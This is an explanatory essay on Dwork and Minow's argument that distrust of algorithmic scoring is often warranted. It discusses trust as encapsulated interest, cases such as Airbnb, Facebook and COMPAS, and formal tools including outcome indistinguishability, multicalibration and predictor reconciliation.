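# Cynthia Dwork and Martha Minow on distrust of artificial intelligence

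## What Dwork and Minow argue, and what they mean by trust

Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist, and Martha Minow, a legal scholar, both at Harvard, published *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The issue was devoted to artificial intelligence and society. Dwork and Minow argue that people often have good reason to distrust the software that scores and classifies them, and that the companies and governments behind it will have to earn trust. The essay ends with proposals for earning it.

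Dwork works on the mathematics of privacy and fairness. In 2006 she helped introduce differential privacy, a way of limiting how much the result of a data analysis can change when one person's record is added or removed. Her work on fairness includes "fairness through awareness" (2011), a formal account of what it means for a classifier to treat people fairly. She won the 2026 Japan Prize for this work. Minow has taught at Harvard Law School since 1981 and was its dean from 2009 to 2017. Her subjects, according to Harvard Law School's profile, *Martha Minow*, include exclusion and discrimination, legal responses to conflict, and the law of communications and new technologies.

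Dwork and Minow are mainly concerned with learned algorithms, which are rules for classifying or scoring cases that a computer derives from past data. Older programs followed steps that a person had written out. A learned algorithm might classify a tumor as benign or estimate a student's chance of graduating within four years. Dwork and Minow also discuss social media platforms, whose algorithms choose which posts and advertisements each user sees. They focus on people whom a system is used to judge, who may never have chosen to use it. The essay opens with *Frankenstein*, *2001* and *The Matrix*, but its argument doesn't involve machines that dominate their makers. It also doesn't discuss chatbots, because it came out some months before ChatGPT.

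### Trust as encapsulated interest

Dwork and Minow begin with a dictionary definition of trust as belief in the reliability or truth of a person or thing. In their example, you send your child out to buy milk. The child may come back without it, which is unreliability, or may bring the milk but keep the change, which is self-dealing. Self-dealing gives you a reason for distrust even though the errand succeeded. They write that we need trust when we lack the time or ability to watch over each task ourselves.

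Dwork and Minow draw on the political theorist Russell Hardin for the part of trust that concerns motives, which he called "encapsulated interest". By the definition in his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, as reproduced by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reason to take my interests seriously. For example, a grocer who hopes to see me next week has a reason to weigh my apples honestly. This kind of trust doesn't require affection or good character. It also covers only the matter at hand, so I may trust the grocer with apples but not with my house keys.

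In his chapter *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Henry Farrell reports the philosopher Laurence Becker's objection that "cognitive" trust of Hardin's sort comes down to knowledge and power. On this view, if I know that the grocer loses money by cheating me, I am merely predicting what he will do rather than trusting him. Farrell thinks Becker oversimplifies. The dispute matters less for Dwork and Minow's purposes, because a person facing an algorithm needs to predict whether a company will look after their interests.

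Trust in institutions is harder to explain than trust in people. A patient seldom knows a surgeon's motives and may never return to the hospital, so the hope of future dealings gives little reason for trust. Dwork and Minow base trust instead on what patients can see. Patients can look at results, at how a hospital guards against mistakes and responds to them, at accreditation by expert boards, and at rules that forbid doctors a financial stake in the number of referrals. These are evidence that the institution serves patients and not itself. Dwork and Minow add that outside review builds no trust if people distrust the reviewers.

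### The argument and its cases

Dwork and Minow do not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To trust someone with a decision about me, I need evidence that they are competent and that their interests include mine.
2. Those who deploy learned algorithms often have other interests, such as cutting costs or holding my attention.
3. The evidence that would reassure me is often missing. Nobody may be able to check my score against the facts, the workings may defy explanation, and I usually have no say in the design.
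4. So distrust is often warranted, meaning that the person who feels it has good grounds for it.

Missing evidence is a reason to withhold trust, which is milder than distrust. I would not leave my bag with a stranger on a train, but I need not suspect him of being a thief. Dwork and Minow tend not to distinguish the two, since they treat the absence of trust as a form of doubt. Distrust requires a further reason: a conflict of interests, a record of errors, or a past betrayal. Dwork and Minow mention all of these. They point to people's experience of discrimination by race, class or gender, and to data that contain only a proxy for the fact of interest, such as re-arrest for reoffending. They also mention officials who use a tool meant to identify detainees who need support after release to decide whether to release them. How well the argument works in each case depends on how much evidence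 there is of such problems.

Their Airbnb case is rather weak evidence. The company bought a firm called Trooly, and with it a patented "trait analyzer" that searches blogs, social networks and databases to score a person's trustworthiness. The patent lists traits such as narcissism, Machiavellianism and "badness". Airbnb said that it was not using the software. Dwork and Minow reply that the purchase alone raises the concern that Airbnb "refuses to encapsulate the interests of those affected". "Refuses" is a strong word for buying a tool that the company said it was not using. The people affected also have conflicting interests. A host wants to know whether a guest is dangerous, and the guest does not want to be labelled a psychopath because of his blog. A company cannot fully serve both. The case does justify being wary and asking what Airbnb plans to do with the patent.

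Social media platforms are a much clearer example of a conflict of interests, because the conflict is part of their business model. They earn most of their money from data about what users do, and every click or failure to click adds a data point, so they try to maximize "engagement". Dwork and Minow cite two Facebook insiders. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former vice president, has claimed that the site is addictive by design, and Sean Parker, an early investor, has acknowledged that its "like" button and news feed exploit weaknesses in human neurochemistry. Outrageous posts also make money, because anger and disgust are forms of engagement.

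The platforms also expose a weakness in Hardin's formula that Dwork and Minow do not discuss. A platform company wants little besides a continuing relationship with its users, which by Hardin's reasoning should lead it to look after them. But this holds only if users who are badly served would notice and leave. Dwork and Minow respond to the objection that users can always quit by saying that most do not know how Facebook uses their data or what harm could follow. Many people feel forced to stay anyway. A company can therefore value the relationship very highly and still neglect its users when leaving is hard or the harm is out of sight.

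Their third case is about privacy. Tim Stobierski had just started a job at a publishing house and was showing his boss a Facebook feature when an advertisement for a gay cruise appeared in his news feed. He had told nobody that he was interested in men. Dwork and Minow distinguish several meanings of "privacy", including seclusion, control over information about oneself, freedom to make intimate decisions without interference, and protection against discrimination. Stobierski stood to lose all of them. They also cite Pew Research Center findings that about half of Facebook users were uncomfortable with the site's collection of their interests, and that 74 percent did not know how to find out what categories it had put them in. The anecdote does not show how the advertisement reached Stobierski, and Facebook may have inferred nothing about him in particular. He had no way to find out, and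 this is the lack of evidence that the third step of the argument describes.

Dwork and Mulligan (2013), in *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*, had already argued that better privacy protection is not the cure, because a classification can disadvantage people whether or not they agreed to hand over the data behind it. Suppose a shop offers discounts to customers who buy free weights and men's shirts. Men routinely get the discount and women do not, even though nobody has recorded anyone's sex. To discover this, or to design the rule to avoid it, the shop needs to know which customers are women. A privacy rule that keeps this data from the shop also hides the discrimination. Dwork and Mulligan suggested letting people outside the system, such as policymakers, define who counts as similar and must therefore be treated similarly, and then running test files to see whether the system complies.

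The point applies to Stobierski. In a note to the 2022 essay, Dwork and Minow describe advertising schemes in which the browser, instead of an advertising network, sorts the user into categories on the user's own machine. These schemes are more private, but the cruise advertisement could still have appeared in front of Stobierski's boss. Differential privacy would not have prevented that either. It limits what an analysis reveals about any one record, but a pattern learned from millions of other people can still fit the person looking at the screen.

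### Can anyone distrust an algorithm?

Encapsulated interest is a theory about motives, and an algorithm has no motives. Some philosophers conclude that we can only rely on machines, and that it is a category mistake to speak of trusting AI. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*. On this view, genuine trust exposes a person to betrayal, which can happen only between people who recognize each other as people. It makes no sense, for example, to feel betrayed by a car.

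Dwork and Minow are open to this criticism because their dictionary definition covers things, Hardin's account does not, and they move between the two without comment. Their example of the milk errand suggests a way to fix the problem. A scoring program can be unreliable, since it can get cases wrong just as a scale can, but only whoever deploys it can engage in self-dealing.

Paaßen and colleagues offer a similar solution. They treat distrust as directed at a practice, meaning the use of a particular system by a particular organization in a particular setting. In their example, a health insurer sets premiums using a program that estimates a person's risk of future illness. Independent agencies have certified the program, but they argue that a policyholder may still be right to distrust it because the insurer makes more money when the estimates are high. A patient would not have this reason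 for distrust if a doctor used the same program to plan check-ups.

The owner's interests can also leave a mark on the algorithm itself. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, accept that AI systems have no beliefs or attitudes, but add that their human owners do, and they look for those attitudes in the place where the owner sets the threshold between yes and no. Take a lender who loses nine times as much by granting a loan that goes bad as by refusing one that the applicant would have repaid. If $p$ is the estimated chance of repayment, the lender keeps its costs lowest by refusing everyone with

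$$p < \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9.$$

Suppose a hundred applicants each score 0.85. If the scores are accurate for the group, about 85 of them would have repaid, but the lender turns all hundred away. The calculation leaves out the harm to those 85 people unless somebody adds it. The software therefore fails, almost literally, to encapsulate their interests, and this failure requires no motive on the software's part. The lender also won't learn that they would have repaid, because people who never got a loan cannot show that they would have paid it back.

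The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account of trust, which Paaßen and colleagues draw on, raises a further difficulty. For Luhmann, trust applies to people who decide to take a risk. An official who adopts a scoring system takes such a risk, but the benefits claimant it scores faces a danger she did not choose. On this view, it is meaningless to ask her to trust the system. This counts against any program for raising "trust in AI" among people who have no choice. It is a weaker objection to the idea of warranted distrust, because a claimant who cannot decline the score can still complain, appeal where an appeal exists, and vote.

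### When distrust is a mistake

Distrust can also be wrong, and people are worse off when it is. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) examine the tendency to prefer a human forecaster or decision-maker to an algorithm. They say this preference appears to be a serious mistake when algorithms generally do better at the task, may or may not be one when nobody knows which does better, and is not one when people do better. The causes they list include a wish to stay in control, moral unease, an exaggerated belief in expert intuition, and ignorance of why algorithms work. People also forgive a human error more readily than the same error by an algorithm.

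In research on bail decisions that Sunstein and Gaffe cite, algorithms outperformed 90 percent of judges, but the best 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithms. The stakes can be high for defendants who prefer a human judge, because they cannot choose one from that top 10 percent.

This is a problem for Dwork and Minow, who name "frequently exposed errors" as a source of distrust. If people judge algorithmic errors more harshly than human ones, exposure will produce more distrust than the errors deserve. Dwork and Minow also never compare an algorithm's record with that of the judge, caseworker or loan officer who would otherwise decide, though a biased and error-prone system can still be fairer than what it replaced.

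But Sunstein and Gaffe measure performance against a goal that someone has to choose. One of the studies they discuss found that ride-share drivers often ignored an algorithm's advice about where to look for passengers. The algorithm was designed to make the best use of the whole fleet, not to maximize each driver's income. Sunstein and Gaffe grant that some drivers may have earned more by ignoring it, though they think following it was probably best for many and perhaps most. Besides knowing how accurate the algorithm was, a driver deciding whether to follow it needed to know whose interests it was designed to serve, which is Hardin's question.

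*Humble Machines* bears on both sides of this dispute. The "misplaced distrust" in its subtitle is distrust of people by systems, as when an automated system in Indiana cut thousands of people off welfare they were entitled to and told them they had failed to cooperate. Knowles and her co-authors consider the public's distrust of AI warranted by such experiences. Yet their account of how that distrust spreads partly supports the other side. Resentment can turn into contempt, and people who feel contempt see all AI systems as one threat and become less open to evidence that a system has improved. Distrust that began with a good reason can then extend to systems to which the reason does not apply, so that someone wronged by a welfare program may refuse a good screening test.

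In a later paper with the same lead author, *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) argue that two people can rightly disagree about the same system. They describe trusting as a gamble that people with money and security can more easily withstand losing. They cite SyRI, a Dutch algorithm that searched government databases for benefits fraud and targeted deprived neighborhoods. A resident of one of those neighborhoods had more to fear from it than a professor in a wealthy suburb. The argument is persuasive about how much each person stands to lose, but less so about facts. The resident and the professor could in principle both find out how often SyRI accused innocent people, and they ought then to agree on the answer. Knowles and her co-authors also acknowledge that they have no figures on how common such distrust is.

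Paaßen and colleagues concede that healthy distrust may leave useful systems idle. They judge the delay worthwhile for many current uses, given the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft. But each use has to be judged separately. Their view seems right for the insurer's risk score, but it is much more doubtful for a program that detects heart disease better than doctors do, because patients will die during the delay and the misconduct of other companies with other systems is weak evidence against this one.

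Dwork and Minow write early on that "Distrust is corrosive" because it makes people anxious and undermines cooperation. Shortly afterwards they remark that distrust, and the vigilance that comes with it, may also protect people against exploitation. Paaßen and colleagues review psychological work finding that people in a distrustful frame of mind are better at resisting false information but also more inclined to reject true information. Whether the protection outweighs the harm depends on how many exploiters there are, and so on whether the distrust is warranted. If distrust protects people from systems that would harm them, then raising trust without changing the systems would leave people worse off. The essay's last sentence, "Trust must be earned", fits this argument better than its stated aim of increasing trust in AI.

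### What surveys can and cannot show

Public feeling about AI has not become warm since 2022. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of Americans in November 2026. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Results varied a good deal with the wording of the questions, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms.

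Concern differs from distrust, since a person can trust a company entirely and still worry about what its product will do to her job. Even questions that use the word "trust" can be unclear. In a review quoted in *Finding Trust in Government*, the scholar Nannestad noted that empirical studies tend to treat trust as whatever their survey questions measure, without a clear idea of what it is. And people asked about "AI" in a 2026 poll may think of a chatbot, a lost job or a superintelligence before they think of a credit score.

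We can't learn from a poll of this kind whether distrust is warranted, because that depends on how often a particular system makes mistakes, whom it harms and who profits from it, and respondents may know none of this. The Facebook users who could not find out how the site had categorized them may have had good reason for distrust without feeling any. Some of Pew's 52 percent may be worried about a system that would serve them well.

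## Predictions about individuals: what cannot be checked and what can be proved

Whether distrust is warranted depends partly on how often a system is wrong, which is hard to find out for many predictions about people. Dwork and Minow write that "there is no ground truth available to check whether the results match reality". Ground truth is the actual fact that a prediction or classification could be checked against. They grant that one can prove where a learned algorithm came from. For instance, an inspector with the training data and the training method could repeat the training and compare the results. But this doesn't prove that the algorithm gives the right answer about a person who was not in the data.

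The claim is too strong as a general statement. When a program classifies a tumor as benign, the answer is either right or wrong, and a pathologist can often determine which. Developers also test the algorithm on past cases they held back and count the errors. This is good evidence about the error rate in similar cases, but not about which of the new answers are wrong. The claim fits predictions better, such as whether a student will graduate within four years, but even there it combines several difficulties that need different remedies.

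### Why the truth is missing

The simplest difficulty is that the outcome lies in the future. When a college scores an applicant, nobody knows yet whether she will graduate. After four years the college can compare its scores with what happened, but by then it has already used them to decide whom to admit. Like the lender, it also doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have done.

Waiting for the outcome does not help when the records contain only a proxy for what one wants to know. Besides re-arrest, Dwork and Minow mention a call to child protective services as a proxy for a child in danger. A call reflects somebody's suspicion, which is sometimes wrong, and some children in danger never prompt a call.

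Suppose 30 percent of released prisoners reoffend in each of two neighborhoods, but police arrest 60 percent of the reoffenders in one and 30 percent in the other. The re-arrest rates are then 18 percent and 9 percent. An algorithm that learns from arrests will give people in the heavily policed neighborhood twice the score for the same behavior, and later arrests will appear to confirm the scores. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes this problem in COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for criminal justice, and attributes it to the human decision to use re-arrest as the proxy for reoffending.

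The distortion is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the crimes that led to no arrest. Researchers often compare people with similar arrest histories, but where arrest rates differ, these people may have committed quite different numbers of crimes. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) shows how this can make a biased tool look fair. It uses national surveys to estimate the missing offenses for people with arrest records in Harris County, so its results depend on how well national figures fit that county. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that the risks of re-arrest and reoffending may also diverge for violent crime, and warns that correcting a tool with arrest data alone could make its bias worse.

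Even with perfect records, a further difficulty would remain, because nobody can observe an individual probability, the chance of an event that happens only once. A student who is said to have a 70 percent chance of graduating will go through college once and either graduate or not, so it is unclear what the 70 percent means. Dwork and Minow ask whether what looks like randomness would turn out to be certainty if we had enough information and computing power.

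### Why counting similar people fails

The natural way to estimate one person's risk is to count outcomes among similar people. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, presumes that this number came from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. Other doctors might have put her in a different category and given her a different number. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give the example of Alice, whose life insurer could group her by age, blood pressure, job or marital status. Each grouping generally yields a different chance of death within the year, and the data do not determine which one is hers.

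Using everything known about Alice makes matters worse. With 33 yes-or-no facts about each person, there are $2^{33}$ possible records, or about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Modern data sets hold far more than 33 facts about each person. Once every record is unique, nobody else matches Alice exactly, so there is nobody else to count. A record can also be unique without being informative. A genome identifies almost anyone, but a lender cannot use it to tell whether that person will repay a loan.

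In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumor was malignant, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring the tumor and the hospital that supplied the data. They then applied every model to the same 100 patients. On average, the models separated malignant from benign tumors very well. But the middle 95 percent of the estimates for each patient spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.99 for one patient. If doctors acted on every estimate of 0.1 or more, about 11 percent of the models would lead to a different decision from the majority for the average patient.

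These figures come from models that each learned from 10,000 simulated patients based on real ones. With only 400 patients, the 11 percent figure rose to 12 percent, so more data of the same kind barely helps. Barreñada and colleagues still defend the use of such models, because a model can improve results for patients as a whole without reliable estimates for each one. This gives a hospital good reason to adopt a model, but gives a patient much less reason to regard the model's estimate as her own risk.

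### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork and Minow propose no formal guarantee for such scores, but they cite one in their endnotes. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask whether anyone could tell the real world from a simulated one in which the scores are true, rather than whether a score equals a person's true probability.

A predictor is a program that gives each person a score between 0 and 1. To simulate an outcome for a student who scores 0.7, one tosses a weighted coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time and writes "graduated" if it does. An auditor then receives a student's file with either the real outcome or the simulated one, and runs a test on it, which is any procedure that outputs 1 or 0. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every test $A$ in a specified set $\mathcal{A}$,

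$$\Big|\Pr[A(i,o_i^*)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde{o}_i)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $i$ is a person picked at random, $o_i^*$ is the real outcome, $\tilde{o}_i$ is the simulated one, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference the auditor will tolerate. It matters only that an output of 1 comes up about equally often in the real and simulated worlds, since the output itself is neither good nor bad.

For example, suppose half of all people are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient test can tell the two halves apart. A predictor that gives everyone a score of 1/2 then passes every efficient test. It is wrong about every person, since each one's true probability is 0 or 1, but nobody with limited computing power could do better or show that the scores are wrong.

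A predictor fails when a test finds a pattern in the real outcomes that its scores don't reflect. Suppose 1,000 students all score 0.7 and 700 of them graduate, so the score matches the overall graduation rate. But in one group of 200, perhaps those who work night shifts, only 100 graduate. The test outputs 1 if a student is in the group and graduated. On real outcomes, it outputs 1 for 100 of the 1,000 students, a rate of 0.10. On simulated outcomes, it does so for about 140, a rate of 0.14. The gap is 0.04, so an auditor with $\varepsilon=0.01$ rejects the predictor. Dividing the gap by the group's share of the students, $0.04/0.2$, gives 0.2, which is how far the score of 0.7 exceeds the group's real graduation rate of 0.5.

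The developer can repair this failure by lowering the group's scores to 0.5 and raising everyone else's to 0.75. Dwork and colleagues build their predictors in much the same way. They look for a test that the current predictor fails, adjust the scores and look again. Each adjustment brings the scores closer to the real probabilities by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end.

The test can also miss large errors in small groups. If the group has only 20 students, of whom 4 graduate, the simulated world contains about 14 graduates from it. The gap is $10/1000=0.01$, so the predictor passes, although it overstates these students' graduation rate by about 50 percentage points. An auditor who cares about small groups needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$, and therefore more data.

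Multicalibration, a fairness requirement from 2018, is closely related. Within each of many specified groups, about 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 must have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score. The students' original scores were calibrated overall but not within the group of 200. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability when auditors see the scores, provided that the groups are matched to the tests.

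Their paper concentrates on yes-or-no outcomes. Later work extends the idea to richer outcomes, and *Defensive Generation* (2026) builds on that work. The open questions in a survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), still included efficient and meaningful definitions for outcomes with several categories and for systems that generate content.

### How much an auditor needs to see

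How strict the requirement is depends on what the auditor may look at. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for estimating whether patients will survive five years. They distinguish four levels of access:

1. **Outcomes only.** The board sees patients' files with real or simulated outcomes, but no scores.
2. **Scores too.** The board also sees the score of each patient in the sample.
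3. **Queries.** The board can run the program on any patient it likes, including patients outside the sample.
4. **Code.** The board can read the program itself.

A test that uses the predictor's scores can detect errors that a test without them misses, even in simple cases. Suppose a new predictor gives 100 of the 200 students a score of 0.8 and the other 100 a score of 0.2, but half of each set graduate. The average score of 0.5 matches the graduation rate, so the earlier test detects no error. A second test outputs 1 for students in the group who received a score of 0.8 and graduated. It outputs 1 at a rate of 0.05 on real outcomes and 0.08 on simulated ones, so the predictor fails.

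A fairly small predictor can satisfy auditors at either of these levels. If $s$ is the size of the largest test, measured in elementary logical operations, Dwork and colleagues state that the predictor's size need grow no faster than $s/\varepsilon^2$, however complicated the real world is. The exponent of 2 may be too low, since Dwork and Tankala (2025) note in *Supersimulators* that all known constructions of multicalibrated predictors need a higher power of $1/\varepsilon$, such as the fourth for one version of the definition. The size still grows only in proportion to $s$.

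An auditor who can query the predictor can use its answers to easy questions to check its answers to hard ones. The proof uses an artificial world whose outcomes encode the answers to counting problems. A clique is a set of people in a network who all know each other. To count the cliques of ten, one can go through the network person by person, count the cliques of nine among each person's acquaintances, add up the results and divide by ten. The auditor can get the counts of nine from the predictor, because other tests have already checked its answers to those smaller problems. Each test is therefore quick, while the predictor has to solve the hard problem itself. Dwork and colleagues show that no predictor of modest size can pass, on the standard but unproved assumption that counting large cliques is very slow.

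They present this result as scientific support for the political demand that auditors get at least query access, and Dwork and Minow cite the paper in their endnote on access. The theorem does support that demand, but in a rather abstract way. It proves that queries help enormously in some possible worlds, and nobody has shown that college or criminal records resemble a clique-counting problem. Queries are also useful for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on the theorem. An auditor can change one entry in a file, such as the neighborhood, and see whether the score changes.

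### What passing the tests leaves open

A predictor can pass the tests and still be wrong about individuals, as the one that scores everyone 1/2 shows. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model can be incorrect without any efficient inspection detecting the error. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), Dwork and Tankala derive a surprising consequence of the earlier paper, which is that however complex reality is, there is a comparatively small predictor that passes tests far larger than itself. This matters more for theory than for practice, because in one of their examples a "small" predictor can have a size of up to $n^{10^{300}}$, where $n$ is the length of a record.

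The guarantee also covers only the tests that somebody chose to include. If nobody included a test for students who work night shifts, their scores may be far off. Adding tests requires few additional past cases, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, as Rothblum explains in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*. But tests can use only what is in the records, and Rothblum warns that the records may be informative about most people yet lack what matters for a minority.

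The tests cannot detect a bad proxy because they treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In the example of the two neighborhoods, scores of 0.18 and 0.09 match the arrest records exactly and would pass any test that compares neighborhoods. An auditor could therefore certify the predictor as accurate even though it doubles the apparent danger of one neighborhood's residents.

Höltgen's account of why calibration is useful helps explain who benefits from such a guarantee. You can learn from calibrated predictions how many events in a set will occur but not which ones, so they suit someone who cares equally about each event, such as a college that wants to know how many of its students will graduate. They don't suit a student in the same way, because she cares about her own graduation in particular. She gains some protection against a predictor that is inaccurate for people like her if the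 tests include a group she belongs to.

### When two predictors disagree

Two predictors can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person very different scores, as the ovarian cancer models did. If a bank refuses someone a loan based on one predictor's score, when it would have approved the loan using an equally accurate predictor, the refusal looks arbitrary. Roth and colleagues argue that the disagreement need not last, because it can be used to identify which predictor to correct.

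Suppose that two predictors disagree about 200 of 1,000 borrowers. One gives each of them a 0.8 chance of repaying and the other gives 0.5. Nobody can check either number for a single borrower, but the bank can look at the 200 together. If 110 repaid, the rate is 0.55, and the predictor that said 0.8 was too high by 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from its scores for this group corrects the average and lowers its mean squared error, the average of (score − outcome)², by the group's share of borrowers times the square of the correction, here $0.2\times0.25^2=0.0125$. The bank then repeats this with the next large disagreement. Because every round reduces one predictor's error by at least a minimum amount, the process must end, and by then the predictors nearly agree about nearly everyone.

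The procedure works quickly in practice. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of predictors for five well-known data sets, including COMPAS. It finished in one to seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256, and in nearly all cases the disagreement fell to zero. With more than two predictors, however, the result depends on the order in which they are reconciled, so some arbitrariness remains. On one data set, different orders led to final errors of 0.155 and 0.146.

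Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees that predictors agree, not that they are right. Both sides must also accept the same data, or at least the same way of sampling it. Many of the ovarian cancer models would not meet this condition, since they were trained on data from different hospitals or measured tumors differently. The method also cannot correct a mistake that the predictors share, because they do not disagree about it. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, therefore also compare each predictor's estimates with the outcomes of similar people and correct them where they are consistently too high or too low.

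Another of their methods is more troubling here. When a person's outcome in the training data contradicts what the good models predict on average, they treat the outcome as an outlier and reverse it. This can remove recording errors, and they report that it can improve accuracy. But it can also reverse the correct record of a student who graduated against all predictions, and her success is the sort of evidence that a distrustful person would want the system to learn from.

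Roth and colleagues consider Kasey, who belongs to the 1 percent of people about whom two reconciled predictors still disagree. The predictors' agreement about everyone else does not help him. Roth and colleagues answer that such cases are rare enough for an institution to treat them specially, by sending them to a panel of experts or by using whichever score is more favorable. This policy is sensible, but Kasey benefits only if the institution adopts it and runs a second predictor.

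### Predicting for a fairer world

Even an accurate prediction can perpetuate an injustice. If a newsroom is hostile to women, a predictor may correctly give a talented woman a low chance of succeeding there. Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, ask when it is possible to learn to predict her chances in a better world using only data from this one.

Simple corrections can fail. Suppose the newsroom adds 0.2 to every woman's score, with a ceiling of 1. If each woman's real chance is 0.5, the corrected average is 0.7. If half the women are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, the corrected average is only 0.6, because a score of 1 cannot rise. Both situations can produce the same outcome data, so no algorithm can learn which corrected average is right.

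A different correction avoids the problem. If 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women succeed, and the rates would be equal in the better world, then replacing each woman's score $p$ with $0.2+0.8p$ raises the women's average to 0.6 in both situations. Every woman gets 0.6 in the first situation, while half get 0.2 and half get 1 in the second. Dwork and colleagues prove that one can learn a multicalibrated predictor for the better world if and only if the correction gives about the same averages for large groups whether the outcomes are truly uncertain or settled in advance.

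Somebody still has to decide what the better world looks like, and equal success rates are only one possibility. Anyone adjusting re-arrest scores for uneven policing in this way would also have to know how uneven the policing is.

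## What disclosure, explanation and participation do for trust

People who receive a score are more likely to want to see how the system works, know why it scored them as it did, or have some say in the decision than to run a statistical test on the score. Dwork and Minow list transparency and participation among the familiar ways of building trust and argue that both are too often missing when algorithms score people.

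"Transparency" can mean several things. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her score. The bank could publish its code, which would mainly interest engineers. It could disclose where the past cases in its data came from, what outcome the algorithm learned to predict and how often it errs for different groups. It could also explain to her why it refused this loan. None of this would give her a say in the decision. For that, she would need a chance to tell the bank, before it decides, that she missed two payments because she was in the hospital.

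### Why publishing the algorithm explains little

Dwork and Minow's case against relying on disclosure rests on what a learned algorithm contains. Training does more than assign weights to facts that people recognize, such as income. It also produces new quantities, called features, by combining those facts. For example, let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be an applicant's age, income and number of missed payments, each rescaled to average zero. A neural network, which is a common kind of learned algorithm, might compute

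$$h=\max(0,\;0.6x_1-1.1x_2+0.4x_3)$$

along with hundreds of similar quantities, and then combine these with one another several times over before it produces a score. The number $h$ tends to be high for older people with low incomes and missed payments, but it has no name and matches no concept that a loan officer would use. The weights are what they are only because they reduced errors on past cases. Dwork and Minow write that combinations of such features "would do nothing to explain outcomes, even to expert auditors".

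They also warn that disclosure can backfire where people are already distrustful. They cite Ethan Zuckerman's book *Distrust* (2021) on how people who live with broken institutions come to see conspiracies in random events.

The argument applies to code much more than to documentation. Anyone can understand a statement that a tool predicts re-arrest and not reoffending, and for someone in a heavily policed neighborhood that statement would be more useful than the code. Dwork and Minow's endnotes cite two proposals for such documentation: datasheets, which record how and why a data set was collected, and model cards, which report how well a model works for different groups. Experts can still learn from code by running it on cases they choose, even when reading it doesn't help them.

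The premise that features are "almost always" unintelligible can also be challenged. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of facts with ordinary meanings, so people can often choose a model they can understand. One of her examples is a short list of rules that a computer learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

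Rudin also objects to explaining a complicated model after the fact. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, one could use the explanation instead.

Rudin's argument is strong for many of Dwork and Minow's own examples, because records about students, defendants and borrowers are mostly tables of facts with ordinary names. A courtroom risk score that nobody can understand may be the result of a choice to buy an opaque product. The argument is weaker for a program that reads tumor scans, where the raw facts are the brightness values of pixels. A rule can also be readable and still have faults, as Rudin's own list does. It predicts arrests, which are a flawed proxy for crime, and it treats young men differently from young women. But a defendant can quickly see both faults, and he can check whether the court counted his prior offenses correctly.

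### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Being able to read a model doesn't necessarily make people better at noticing when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model whose workings only some of them could see. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting what it would do, but people who could see inside the model were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Rudin's case for interpretable models doesn't depend on this kind of spot check, since experts can study a readable rule at leisure before anyone uses it. But the result gives reason to doubt that showing a busy caseworker the reasons for a model's output will help them catch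 its errors.

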